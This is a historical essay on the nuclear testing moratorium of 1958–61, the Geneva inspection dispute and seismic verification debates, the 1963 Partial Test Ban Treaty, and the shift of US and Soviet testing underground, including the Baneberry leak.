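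These experiments were a reasonable response to a real danger, and they had no practical value for designing new weapons of the kind then entering service. But because the halt was unwritten, each government could decide for itself what counted as a test. The US government did so in secret, and the public learned of the programme only in 1976, from the memoirs of George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could say whether Soviet laboratories were doing similar experiments, or what they counted as a test.

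### The Soviet resumption

President Kennedy took office in January 1961 under pressure to test. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged him to resume testing if sixty days of negotiation brought no agreement. By July the public favoured resuming unilaterally by more than two to one, according to a Gallup poll. Kennedy asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the Soviet Union might already be testing in secret. The panel reported early in August that secret tests were feasible, that no evidence showed whether any had taken place, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume. Kennedy decided to prepare for underground tests but not to hold any yet.

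The Berlin crisis was then at its height. East Germany closed the border within the city on 13 August, and Kennedy sent reinforcements to the American garrison. On 28 August the Soviet Union warned aircraft to avoid an area over Siberia. Two days later it announced on Moscow radio that it would resume testing, citing Western military preparations, the French explosions and signs that the United States was about to test underground. The first test, of 16 kilotons, took place on 1 September.

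On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests, to be monitored by each side's own instruments. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the next two days. Kennedy announced on 5 September that American testing would resume underground, and the first shot took place in Nevada on 15 September. According to the Press report *Two Explosions As U.S. Resumes Testing* (1961), the White House kept reporters away from the explosions and said it would not announce every test.

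The Soviet series peaked on 30 October with the 50-megaton bomb. Khrushchev had told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, in late July that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton weapon, and the bomb was a reduced version of that design. Foster's foreword gives the yield as 63 megatons, a quarter above the Soviet figure.

The Arms Control Association's tally shows how sharply testing stopped and restarted.

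| Country | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All four | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

Other lists give slightly different totals, such as 57 Soviet tests in 1961. Foster counts only 45 in the 65 days from 1 September. The difference may be mostly small explosions that American instruments missed.

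### Whether the Soviet Union prepared while it negotiated

Kennedy believed that it had, and the scale of the series makes it hard to disagree. Foster counted 14 shots above a megaton. The AEC's general manager estimated in September 1961 that the United States would need at least three months to prepare large tests overseas. Khrushchev told McCloy at the end of July that he was still holding off his scientists, yet the first explosion came about a month later. Either he had already decided to test, or his government had made the bombs and test sites ready in case he did. The American documents cannot show which, and the difference matters for judging his good faith.

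The United States was also preparing to test, and much of the 1961 AEC correspondence that Ogle quotes concerns doing so without anyone noticing. In May Bradbury wrote that Los Alamos had five devices on the shelf for immediate firing. That month Austin Betts, who ran the AEC's weapons division, ordered its test office to keep its miners at work in Nevada and to charge them to Vela Uniform, a research programme on detecting underground explosions, although some of the work would serve weapons tests. Betts also warned that disclosure might suggest the United States was not negotiating in good faith. In July reporters toured the site and published stories about tunnels for nuclear tests. The Soviet claim that Washington was close to testing had some basis, but it was exaggerated, since Kennedy had not decided to resume.

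The statements of 1958 and 1959 did not forbid preparations for testing. The Soviet Union did break its pledge not to test before the Western nations, unless the French explosions count as Western tests. It also gave about two days' notice. American preparations were much smaller and covered only underground shots. Still, each government had prepared for the other's return to testing, and because there was no agreed period of notice, the one that had prepared more thoroughly had a good deal to gain by resuming first.

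### Whether either side gained

A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe forecast in March 1958 that the United States would lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year. That November, Bethe told Herter that the country already had weapons of every type and yield. A halt at that point should have favoured the United States by preserving its lead.

Those who wanted to resume testing argued that the American lead was shrinking, either through secret Soviet tests or through American inactivity alone. Bradbury and Carson Mark, his chief theorist, rejected both points in July 1961. Neither man thought the Soviet Union had tested secretly, and Mark added that explosions small enough to hide could not have changed the strategic balance much. If the United States resumed, they expected perhaps twice the yield for a given weight in larger weapons and some gain in efficiency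 in smaller ones. Bethe's draft for the Panofsky panel expressed more concern about the longer term. It described no single test as urgent but called an indefinite halt technically unwise, and it concluded that the decision should be made on political grounds.

Kennedy asked the panel whether they would still resume underground testing if the Soviet Union was not cheating and the American tests led it to test in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Bradbury said no, and Foster said yes. Bradbury explained that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States if it tested in the atmosphere while American designers stayed underground. This was roughly the situation for seven months from September 1961, although the Soviet Union had resumed testing first. Any Soviet advantage probably came more from this period of intensive testing, and from having prepared for it, than from the 34-month halt.

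The halt did cause technical problems for the United States. Ogle died before finishing his book, and his editors added an epilogue quoting Robert Thorn, co-author of the history of the hydronuclear experiments. Thorn recalled that Los Alamos had relied on its computer codes to certify some weapons during the moratorium without testing them. When testing resumed, some worked and others did not. The editors themselves claim that a large part of the stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s if the halt had lasted.

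The untested weapons are good evidence that designers overrated their calculations. The larger claim deserves more caution, because the editors, including Thorn's co-author Donald Westervelt, were veterans of the test programme and were writing in 1985, when the United States was rejecting a new Soviet moratorium. The failures also fit the National Academy of Sciences' point about designs that had too few tests during development. A laboratory that fielded only proven designs during a halt would have avoided many of these failures, but it would have had fewer new weapons.

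### Delay or bunching

The halt seems to have shifted tests to other years more than it prevented them. The three powers held 464 tests from 1957 to 1963, an average of 66 a year, compared with 55 in 1957. The United States more than doubled its count in 1958 as the deadline approached, and then held 96 tests in 1962. Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the Soviet Union had also held a series of "unprecedented intensity" before its announcement of March 1958.

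This comparison is limited because nobody knows how many tests the three countries would have held without a halt. The annual numbers were already climbing in 1957. If they had kept climbing, the halt prevented many explosions, even allowing for the rush of tests before and after it.

The halt delayed weapon designs that needed new test data but hardly slowed others. According to Thorn and Westervelt, American thermonuclear weapons were well developed by October 1958, and the laboratories had already carried out the key tests behind later cruise missiles and missiles with several warheads. Work based on those results could continue. However, delivery of one weapon that had been close to production slipped until well after testing resumed. The hydronuclear experiments showed that it was unsafe and pointed to a safe version, but nobody knew what yield that version would have, and the final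 design required a long series of explosions. Three years was also short enough for designers to save up their questions. They might have given some up if the halt had seemed likely to last.

### The lesson about readiness

The events of 1961 convinced American officials that they had been caught unprepared. The joint task force that ran the Pacific tests had disbanded on 30 June, two months before the Soviet announcement, and the overseas site was largely dismantled. Nevada was in better condition because work on civil explosions, nuclear rockets and seismic detection had kept contractors and technicians employed there. Ogle counted eight or ten new places at the site suitable for full-scale underground shots, though he thought too much of the money had gone into tunnels when weapons tests needed vertical shafts.

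In mid-August Betts estimated that only a few tests, perhaps four, could produce useful measurements at short notice. Cable was scarce, and fear of publicity had kept anyone from authorising drilling. On 31 August Betts told the laboratories to aim for a first shot on 14 September and to prioritise meeting that date over collecting data. Bradbury replied that his senior staff thought the procedure "insane". The test took place on 15 September, one day late.

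Atmospheric testing took much longer to restart. Air drops near Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, began only in late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet resumption. The delay was partly technical, but Kennedy was also reluctant to add to the fallout, and the United States had to get Britain's agreement to use the island. The case that the United States was unprepared is therefore strong for large atmospheric tests but fairly weak for underground tests, which resumed within 15 days of the Soviet resumption.

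Early in 1962 Kennedy argued that the government of a free society could not keep first-rate scientists working on experiments that might never take place, or hold whole laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He wanted no more halts without inspection, which was to cover preparations as well as explosions. Ogle's editors concluded from the same events that people and equipment stay ready only if they have other useful work closely related to testing.

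The Joint Chiefs made readiness to resume atmospheric tests one of their conditions for accepting the 1963 treaty. For some years the Air Force kept aircraft equipped for such tests and rehearsed with laboratory staff. As a return to atmospheric testing seemed less likely, the programme lost money to more pressing needs, and in 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support. Ten years later the editors judged that the military no longer had the expertise to run atmospheric tests.

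## The dispute over inspections and the treaty of 1963

From October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated in Geneva over a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal. An underground test can resemble an earthquake from far away, so a complete ban seemed to need on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event. The governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow.

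### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out seismic waves. The fastest, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air, and seismologists can locate the source by comparing arrival times at several stations. The location alone does not show whether the source was an earthquake or an explosion. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, reported in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* that the American system was at least 90% certain to detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear.

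In 1958 seismologists had one accepted way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first P-wave should move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground should first move up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement at any station therefore ruled out an explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains why this proved unreliable. P-waves often grow gradually out of the background vibration, so nobody can be sure which way the ground moved first.

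A better method of telling explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiators. Both produce surface waves, which travel more slowly than the waves through the Earth's interior. In 1963 James Brune and two colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest they found from explosions of similar strength. Seismologists later made this a routine test by giving each event two magnitudes, one for the interior waves and one for the surface waves. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the ground motion. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of only 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have reached about 6.1.

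### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet government treated the meeting as a preliminary to a treaty that both sides had in effect accepted, while the American government wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

The scientists found atmospheric tests easy to identify because earthquakes don't produce radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, they agreed that ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere by sampling its fallout. Aircraft could then collect fresher samples to determine when and where the explosion took place.

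Underground tests were much harder to monitor, and the three main delegations proposed networks of very different sizes. The Soviet scientists suggested 100 to 110 control posts, or monitoring stations, and thought that existing earthquake stations could deal with underground explosions. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90% of events at 5 kilotons. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's. The size of each network depended on the smallest explosion its designers wanted to identify, and they could not choose that threshold on seismological grounds alone.

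The experts' report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that even Penney's network would leave 20 to 100 unidentified earthquakes a year that might be mistaken for 5-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 100 to 200 square kilometres around each one. The conference did not settle who could order a search. The Western delegations wanted to inspect every unidentified event, while the Soviet delegation wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts also did not discuss how a government might hide a test, an omission that Edward Teller soon attacked.

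### How new tests changed the estimates

When the experts met, they had measurements from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the Commission raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the same day's recording contains many other signals of similar size, so it was weak evidence that the test had been detected there.

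In October 1958 the United States set off eight more underground explosions in Nevada in a series called Hardtack II. Only two, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave useful seismic data. American seismologists concluded from these data that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, and they lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. The change was well within the margin of error, but it greatly increased the estimated number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for an explosion of a given yield, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones.

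In January 1959 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told the Soviet delegation that the Geneva system would meet its 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year might resemble 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Soviet scientists objected that the Hardtack instruments differed from those the experts had specified. This objection was weak because the American instruments had performed better in a comparison. Their objection to the averaging was stronger, because it included stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the source, a "shadow zone" where a layer in the Earth's mantle weakens the waves. Including these stations lowered the magnitudes calculated for the Logan and Blanca explosions.

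Romney's estimate was badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that they could not distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion was close to zero. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, and the later figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated how faint a signal the network could use. His third error concerned the relation between yield and magnitude, for which he apparently used

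*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. On this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put it at about 10 kilotons for a typical explosion in Nevada, and 2.5 at what became the main Soviet test site. With so few explosions to learn from, large errors were to be expected. But all three made a ban look harder to monitor than it was.

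### Decoupling

Early in 1959 the physicist Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, described how a state might hide a large underground test. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock, which produces strong seismic waves. In a sufficiently large cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this effect, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, or about 2.5 units of seismic magnitude. The Geneva system would then not have been expected to detect a 20-kiloton explosion.

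A government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner reported in March 1959 that a tenfold reduction was more likely. Latter and Hans Bethe presented the theory in Geneva later that year. Soviet scientists eventually accepted the physics but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice. They also asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat on it.

In 1960 American scientists tested the idea with conventional explosives in salt, in Project Cowboy. An explosion in a cavity gave a signal about 120 times weaker than that of an explosion packed in the same salt. Supporters of the theory said this was consistent with the larger figure, which compared a cavity in salt with an explosion packed in tuff, the volcanic rock of the Nevada site. Cowboy proved the principle, but only with small charges. The United States planned a follow-up that included a cavity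 for a nuclear explosion of just 100 tons, expected to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun the cavity, which suggests how difficult a secret test of many kilotons would have been.

Decoupling nevertheless strongly affected the political argument. Daley uses it to illustrate Nancy Gallagher's view that the standard of "adequate" verification is a political choice. The danger was real, but its size depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as decisive. Supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught.

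### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States dropped its demand to inspect every unidentified event. It proposed to ban underground explosions above magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30% of the unidentified events, which by its estimate meant 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that a moratorium covered smaller tests, but did not say how many inspections it would accept.

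| Date | American demand (inspections a year in the Soviet Union) | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| End of 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| June 1963 | 7 | None |

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the American government believed a promise to disarm meant nothing without controls, while the Soviet government believed controls without disarmament amounted to espionage. Soviet negotiators therefore treated the number of inspections as a political concession, but the Americans tied it to the number of suspicious events.

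In 1962 new records from Vela, the American research programme on detection, suggested that the Soviet Union had 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not about 100 as American scientists had thought. Only 10 to 15 of these would remain unidentified. Jacobson and Stein (1966) observe in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the earlier demand for 12 to 20 inspections would have applied to this group. The West had therefore, in effect, been asking to inspect every unidentified event.

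Time reported that Washington was considering a new policy based on these results. Until then the Western plan had included 19 control posts in the Soviet Union, run by international teams. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a complete ban without a magnitude threshold, with fewer inspections and with stations that each country would staff itself. They now expected 50 to 75 unidentified events of all sizes a year in the Soviet Union, most of them around the Kamchatka Peninsula.

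The misunderstanding over numbers began that autumn. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, met Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet scientists in 1958. Wiesner told him he was confident that Washington could reduce its own figure if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections. At about the same time the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, met privately twice with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean maintained that he had spoken of eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev said Dean had called two to four sufficient.

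By his own account, which the American editor Norman Cousins published, Khrushchev persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three inspections because he believed this would secure a treaty. He made the offer in a letter to Kennedy dated 19 December 1962. Kennedy was delighted that the Soviet Union had accepted inspections again, but replied that Dean had never mentioned fewer than eight. Khrushchev felt betrayed and later said that he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

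Jacobson and Stein interviewed many of the American participants and concluded that Wiesner did not mean to suggest three or four inspections. But American delegates never denied the Soviet account of his conversation, and some officials conceded that Moscow might have honestly misunderstood him. A misunderstanding is the most plausible explanation, because Wiesner was trying to restart the talks without naming a figure, and a Soviet listener could easily have assumed he meant the number Moscow had offered before.

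In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, was reportedly ready to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would be enough. The two sides also disagreed about procedure. The Americans wanted to settle how an inspection would work before agreeing on a final number. They proposed that the other nuclear side should choose the events to inspect and supply the leader and most of the experts for each team. The team would have up to six weeks to search as much as 500 square kilometres. The Soviet negotiators refused to discuss any of this until the United States accepted the Soviet number.

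### Whether the gap justified the deadlock

The chance of catching a hidden test can be worked out for a simplified case. Suppose that *N* unidentified events occur in a year, that *k* of them are secret tests, and that inspectors visit *n* sites drawn at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the tests is

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. As an illustration with invented numbers, let 5 of 100 events be tests. Seven inspections then catch at least one with a chance of about 31%, and three with a chance of about 14%.

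Real inspectors would have used seismic records, satellites and agents to pick the most suspicious events, rather than drawing sites at random. Suppose this narrows the 100 events to 20 that still include all five tests. The table also shows what happens if inspectors who reach the site of a real test find proof only half the time.

| Illustrative case | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
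|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from 100 events | 14% | 31% | 68% |
| Drawn at random from a shortlist of 20 | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Same shortlist, proof found half the time | 34% | 63% | 97% |

Seven inspections are always better than three if the sites are chosen the same way, but the choice of sites matters more than the number. Three inspections of sites from a good shortlist are more useful than seven of sites picked at random. A government planning to cheat would also have to consider several years of inspections, and the damage if even one found a violation.

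William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued reasonably for the higher number. A country would need to save one or two inspections for the end of the year, because the other side could test freely once the quota was used up. With a quota of three, that might leave only one inspection for most of the year.

Other evidence weakens the case for insisting on seven inspections a year. Scientists in the Vela programme told Congress in March 1963 that they could not estimate the chance of identifying an explosion, and that a carefully planned test would probably leave inspectors without proof. SIPRI's *Verification* likewise judges on-site inspection much less useful than many in the West believed. Inspections also did nothing about explosions too small for seismic stations to detect, so four more a year would not have helped with those. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon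 official, had testified in 1962 that tests below 3 kilotons could settle most of the important scientific questions, and that the Soviet Union might hide tests of 2 or 3 kilotons in loose soil.

The gap between three and seven inspections was therefore too small to justify the deadlock on technical grounds, but closing it would probably not have produced a treaty. A survey by Senator Joseph Clark's staff in May 1963 found at most 57 senators in favour of the American proposal with seven inspections, ten short of the two-thirds needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that even seven would not deter cheating and that the proposal was "not consistent with the national security". They wanted any treaty to permit tests too small to detect. Wiesner later wrote that the administration had reason to doubt that the Senate would accept a complete ban with any number of inspections. This fits Gallagher's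 argument well. Much of the resistance in Washington came from people who wanted to go on testing, and a better inspection system could not have satisfied them.

### The turn to a partial ban

A ban that left out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspections. Eisenhower had suggested one for the lower atmosphere in April 1959, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain presented a draft that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union rejected it because it would "legalise" underground testing, in which the Americans had much more experience.

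The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war and made both more willing to settle disputes. The heavy testing of 1961 and 1962 had raised radioactivity worldwide, and some scientists warned about iodine-131 in milk. Both sides also had less to gain from atmospheric tests. Jacobson and Stein report that the two countries seemed to be approaching the theoretical limits of what such tests could teach them, while American strategy was moving away from very large warheads.

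Even some critics of a complete test ban in Washington supported a partial one. Senator Thomas Dodd had attacked the American position in Geneva as too generous, but on 27 May 1963 he introduced a resolution in favour of banning tests that contaminated the air or the oceans. The resolution had 34 sponsors from both parties.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He announced that senior negotiators would soon meet in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Khrushchev told the British politician Harold Wilson that it was the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming Western broadcasts. But four days later Khrushchev ruled out any inspections. On 2 July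 he offered a partial ban that, for the first time, did not include a moratorium on underground tests.

Kennedy still hoped for a complete ban and named it as the aim in his speech. The speech probably helped the talks by convincing Khrushchev that Kennedy wanted an agreement, but it did not change the Soviet position on inspections.

### The Moscow talks and Article I

The talks opened on 15 July 1963. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, led the American delegation, and Lord Hailsham led the British one. They tried to reopen the question of a complete ban and had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, to discuss it. Soviet officials told them that all the Soviet seismologists were out of town or busy. After a few days the delegations turned to the Western draft of August 1962 and initialled a treaty on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August.

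Article I of the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) obliges each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" at any place under its control in either of two circumstances:

- in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, including territorial waters and the high seas;
- in any other environment, if the explosion causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territory of the state that carries it out.

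The parties also promise not to cause, encourage or take part in such explosions anywhere else.

The rule about debris came from the 1962 draft, and the reasons for it were practical. Without flights over Soviet territory, the West could reliably identify a test only if debris crossed the border. The rule also stopped a state from covering a bomb with a little earth and calling the test underground, and it allowed for the small leaks that often follow a properly buried explosion. But the treaty sets no minimum amount of debris, so on a strict reading even a very small leak could be a violation.

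The words "any other nuclear explosion" extend the ban to explosions for civil engineering. The Western draft had provisions allowing some of these explosions and permitting withdrawal, while the first Soviet draft had neither provision. The final text omits the first but lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty has no time limit, and any amendment needs the agreement of all three original parties.

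The treaty contains no provisions for monitoring, so each government relies on its own instruments. In 1962 American officials had admitted that theirs were far from complete. They had only a limited ability to detect explosions in space, and the first Vela satellites were not due until the autumn of 1963. They had decided against buying the underwater microphones best suited to finding tests at sea. Atmospheric tests in the Soviet Union below one kiloton might also escape notice. The American government accepted these gaps, although it had refused a complete ban partly because small underground tests might go undetected. The risks differed, since a state can prepare an underground test much more discreetly than one in space. Even so, the government applied a more lenient standard to the treaty it could get through the Senate.

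### The hope of constraining China

Kennedy also wanted a treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, which was close to its first test. The atmosphere was the easiest place for a new nuclear state to test. If nearly every other country had renounced atmospheric tests, China would suffer politically for holding them. Kennedy asked Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act to stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

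The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing also helped the treaty, because it gave Khrushchev less reason to protect China's freedom to test. The two Communist parties were holding talks in Moscow that July, and the day before the test-ban negotiations opened, the Soviet party published a long list of its grievances against the Chinese. China and France refused to join the treaty, so it did not bind them, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

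### The four safeguards and the Senate

Kennedy needed the support of the Joint Chiefs to get the treaty through the Senate. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, testified that they could recommend it only with four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests to improve the American arsenal;
- modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes;
- the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
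- better means of detecting violations.

Kennedy accepted all four safeguards. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that Kennedy had won the chiefs' support at the expense of serious harm to disarmament. The treaty merely permitted underground tests, but the first safeguard was a domestic commitment to hold many of them.

The weapons laboratories disagreed about the treaty. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it provided the government ran a vigorous underground testing programme. John Foster of Livermore opposed it on military and technical grounds, and Teller told senators that ratifying it would give away the country's future safety. Teller wanted atmospheric tests chiefly to learn more about the effects of weapons, and underground tests could only partly replace them for this purpose. Bethe regretted that the treaty did not ban all tests but welcomed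 it as a first step.

In September the Senate consented to the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds. Kennedy had wanted more than the minimum so that the treaty could lead to further agreements. By the end of the year 113 other states had signed.

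## Weapons development moves underground, 1963–1974

When the PTBT took effect in October 1963, the United States had already moved nearly all its Nevada testing underground, and Soviet designers soon followed. Both countries then tested more often than they had in the mid-1950s.

### Test rates before and after the treaty

A fair comparison of testing before and after the treaty has to leave out the years from 1958 to 1963, because the voluntary halt pushed tests into the years on either side of it and the Soviet Union held none in 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union held 175 tests in 1962 and 54 in 1964, but the treaty did not cause all of that two-thirds drop.

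The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy and exclude joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the Arms Control Association up to 1965 and from Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* after that.

| Period | US tests | US average per year | Soviet tests | Soviet average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1957 | 85 | 17 | 46 | 9 |
| 1964–1970 | 314 | 45 | 110 | 16 |
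| 1971–1975 | 119 | 24 | 104 | 21 |

The American testing rate rose to more than two and a half times its earlier level, and the Soviet rate rose by about 70%. Not all of these tests were for weapons; according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, 156 of the 715 Soviet tests from 1949 to 1990 had peaceful purposes. Testing was already increasing before the treaty, with 32 American tests in 1957 alone, so the treaty did not necessarily cause the rise, but there is no sign that it held testing back. The American rate fell by almost half after 1970, before any new limit applied, which suggests that the number of tests depended more on budgets and the demand for new warheads than on treaty limits.

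Much of this testing was secret at the time. An earlier official list, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, includes only 95 of the 182 American tests on the full list for 1969 to 1974, and 8 of the 27 for 1972.

Soviet tests became smaller on average, but their combined yield stayed high. Atomic Archive gives a total of 24.5 megatons for 1956 to 1960 and 21.2 megatons for 1971 to 1975, when every Soviet test was underground.

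### How underground testing became routine

In July 1957, the first American test in a deep shaft, Pascal-A, exploded at the bottom of an open 499-foot hole. Radioactive material shot out of the top, although about 90% of the fission products stayed below. The Rainier test two months later was the first designed to keep all radioactive material underground, and it showed that engineers could collect useful data from a sealed explosion.

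The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for the US Congress, explains how the surrounding rock contains the explosion. Within milliseconds the explosion vaporises the rock nearest to it and opens a cavity full of high-pressure steam. The cavity grows for a few tenths of a second, until its pressure roughly matches the weight of the rock above. The rock that the shock wave pushed outwards then springs back and squeezes the cavity from all sides, which closes cracks and stops new ones from opening.

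Molten rock, which holds most of the radioactive products, collects at the bottom of the cavity and hardens. Hours or days later the roof often falls in, and the cold rubble condenses the steam. Porous rock absorbs much of the remaining gas, and plugs keep it from escaping through the shaft. The rock does not need to be strong, but very weak material such as wet clay cannot hold the stress.

Engineers tested underground for more than a decade before they had a good theory of why this worked. Some early explanations amounted to little more than a "mystical magical membrane". In practice, engineers relied on a rule for depth. The first version, based on Rainier, was

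*D* = 300 ∛*Y*

where *D* is the depth in feet and *Y* the yield in kilotons. In October 1958 they buried a device at exactly this depth for the first time, in the Blanca test, and it vented. They then added a few hundred feet as a margin. By the 1980s they generally used 400 in place of 300, with a minimum depth of 600 feet. That puts a 20-kiloton device about 1,090 feet down and a one-megaton device 4,000 feet down. Because depth grows with the cube root of yield, a device eight times as powerful needs a hole only twice as deep.

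Designers could still learn most of what they wanted to know about a device from an underground test. Cables carried measurements up the shaft to recording trailers. After the rock melted by the explosion had hardened, crews drilled into it for radioactive samples, which showed how well the device had performed. The United States had also tested year-round since September 1961, so designers no longer had to wait for the next Pacific test series.

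Drilling a shaft for an underground test took six to eight weeks but could be done well in advance, and by the 1980s each laboratory kept a stock of finished holes. Tunnel tests, which mostly measured weapons effects, took longer to prepare. Miners working three shifts a day might need a year to remove a million cubic feet of rock.

In the late 1980s, testing at the Nevada site cost roughly $810 million a year for 12 to 15 tests, or about $55 million to $70 million each. These averages include the site's fixed costs, so they were probably lower in the 1960s, when tests were more frequent. The United States could clearly afford to test underground at a high rate.

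### Baneberry and other leaks

Underground tests sometimes leaked radiation, and the worst American leak after the treaty came from the Baneberry test on 18 December 1970. Its radioactive cloud rose to 8,000 feet, and instruments detected particles across the Canadian border. The test controller was slow to issue a warning, and radiation reached a camp where hundreds of workers were stationed, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

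Investigators first blamed an undetected water table. A later analysis attributed the leak to three geological features instead: wet clay too weak to hold the stress around the cavity, a buried face of hard rock that reflected the explosion's energy, and a nearby fault that gave the gas a path to the surface. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended testing for about seven months. In March 1971 a new panel, with more experts on rock and groundwater, began reviewing the containment plan for every test.

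The Office of Technology Assessment compared the releases in curies, a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays a second.

| Source | Release in curies |
|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests in Nevada, 1951–1963 | 12,000,000,000 |
| 30 leaking underground tests, 1958–1970 | 25,300,000 |
| Baneberry alone | 6,700,000 |
| All US underground tests, 1971–1988 | 54,000 |
| A single 1-kiloton explosion above ground | 10,000,000 |

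Even Baneberry released less radioactivity than a one-kiloton explosion in the open air would have. But the sharp drop in leakage after 1970 shows that much of the earlier leakage was avoidable, and that the government spent more on preventing it only because of a public accident.

The leaks also caused disputes under the treaty's rule on debris crossing borders, because the two governments defined debris differently. The Soviet government included only particles, while the American government also included gases. In January 1965 American aircraft and instruments in the Far East collected debris from a Soviet test, and the Soviet government denied that any had crossed the border. A Soviet explosion of about 1.2 megatons in October 1966 led to another protest and denial.

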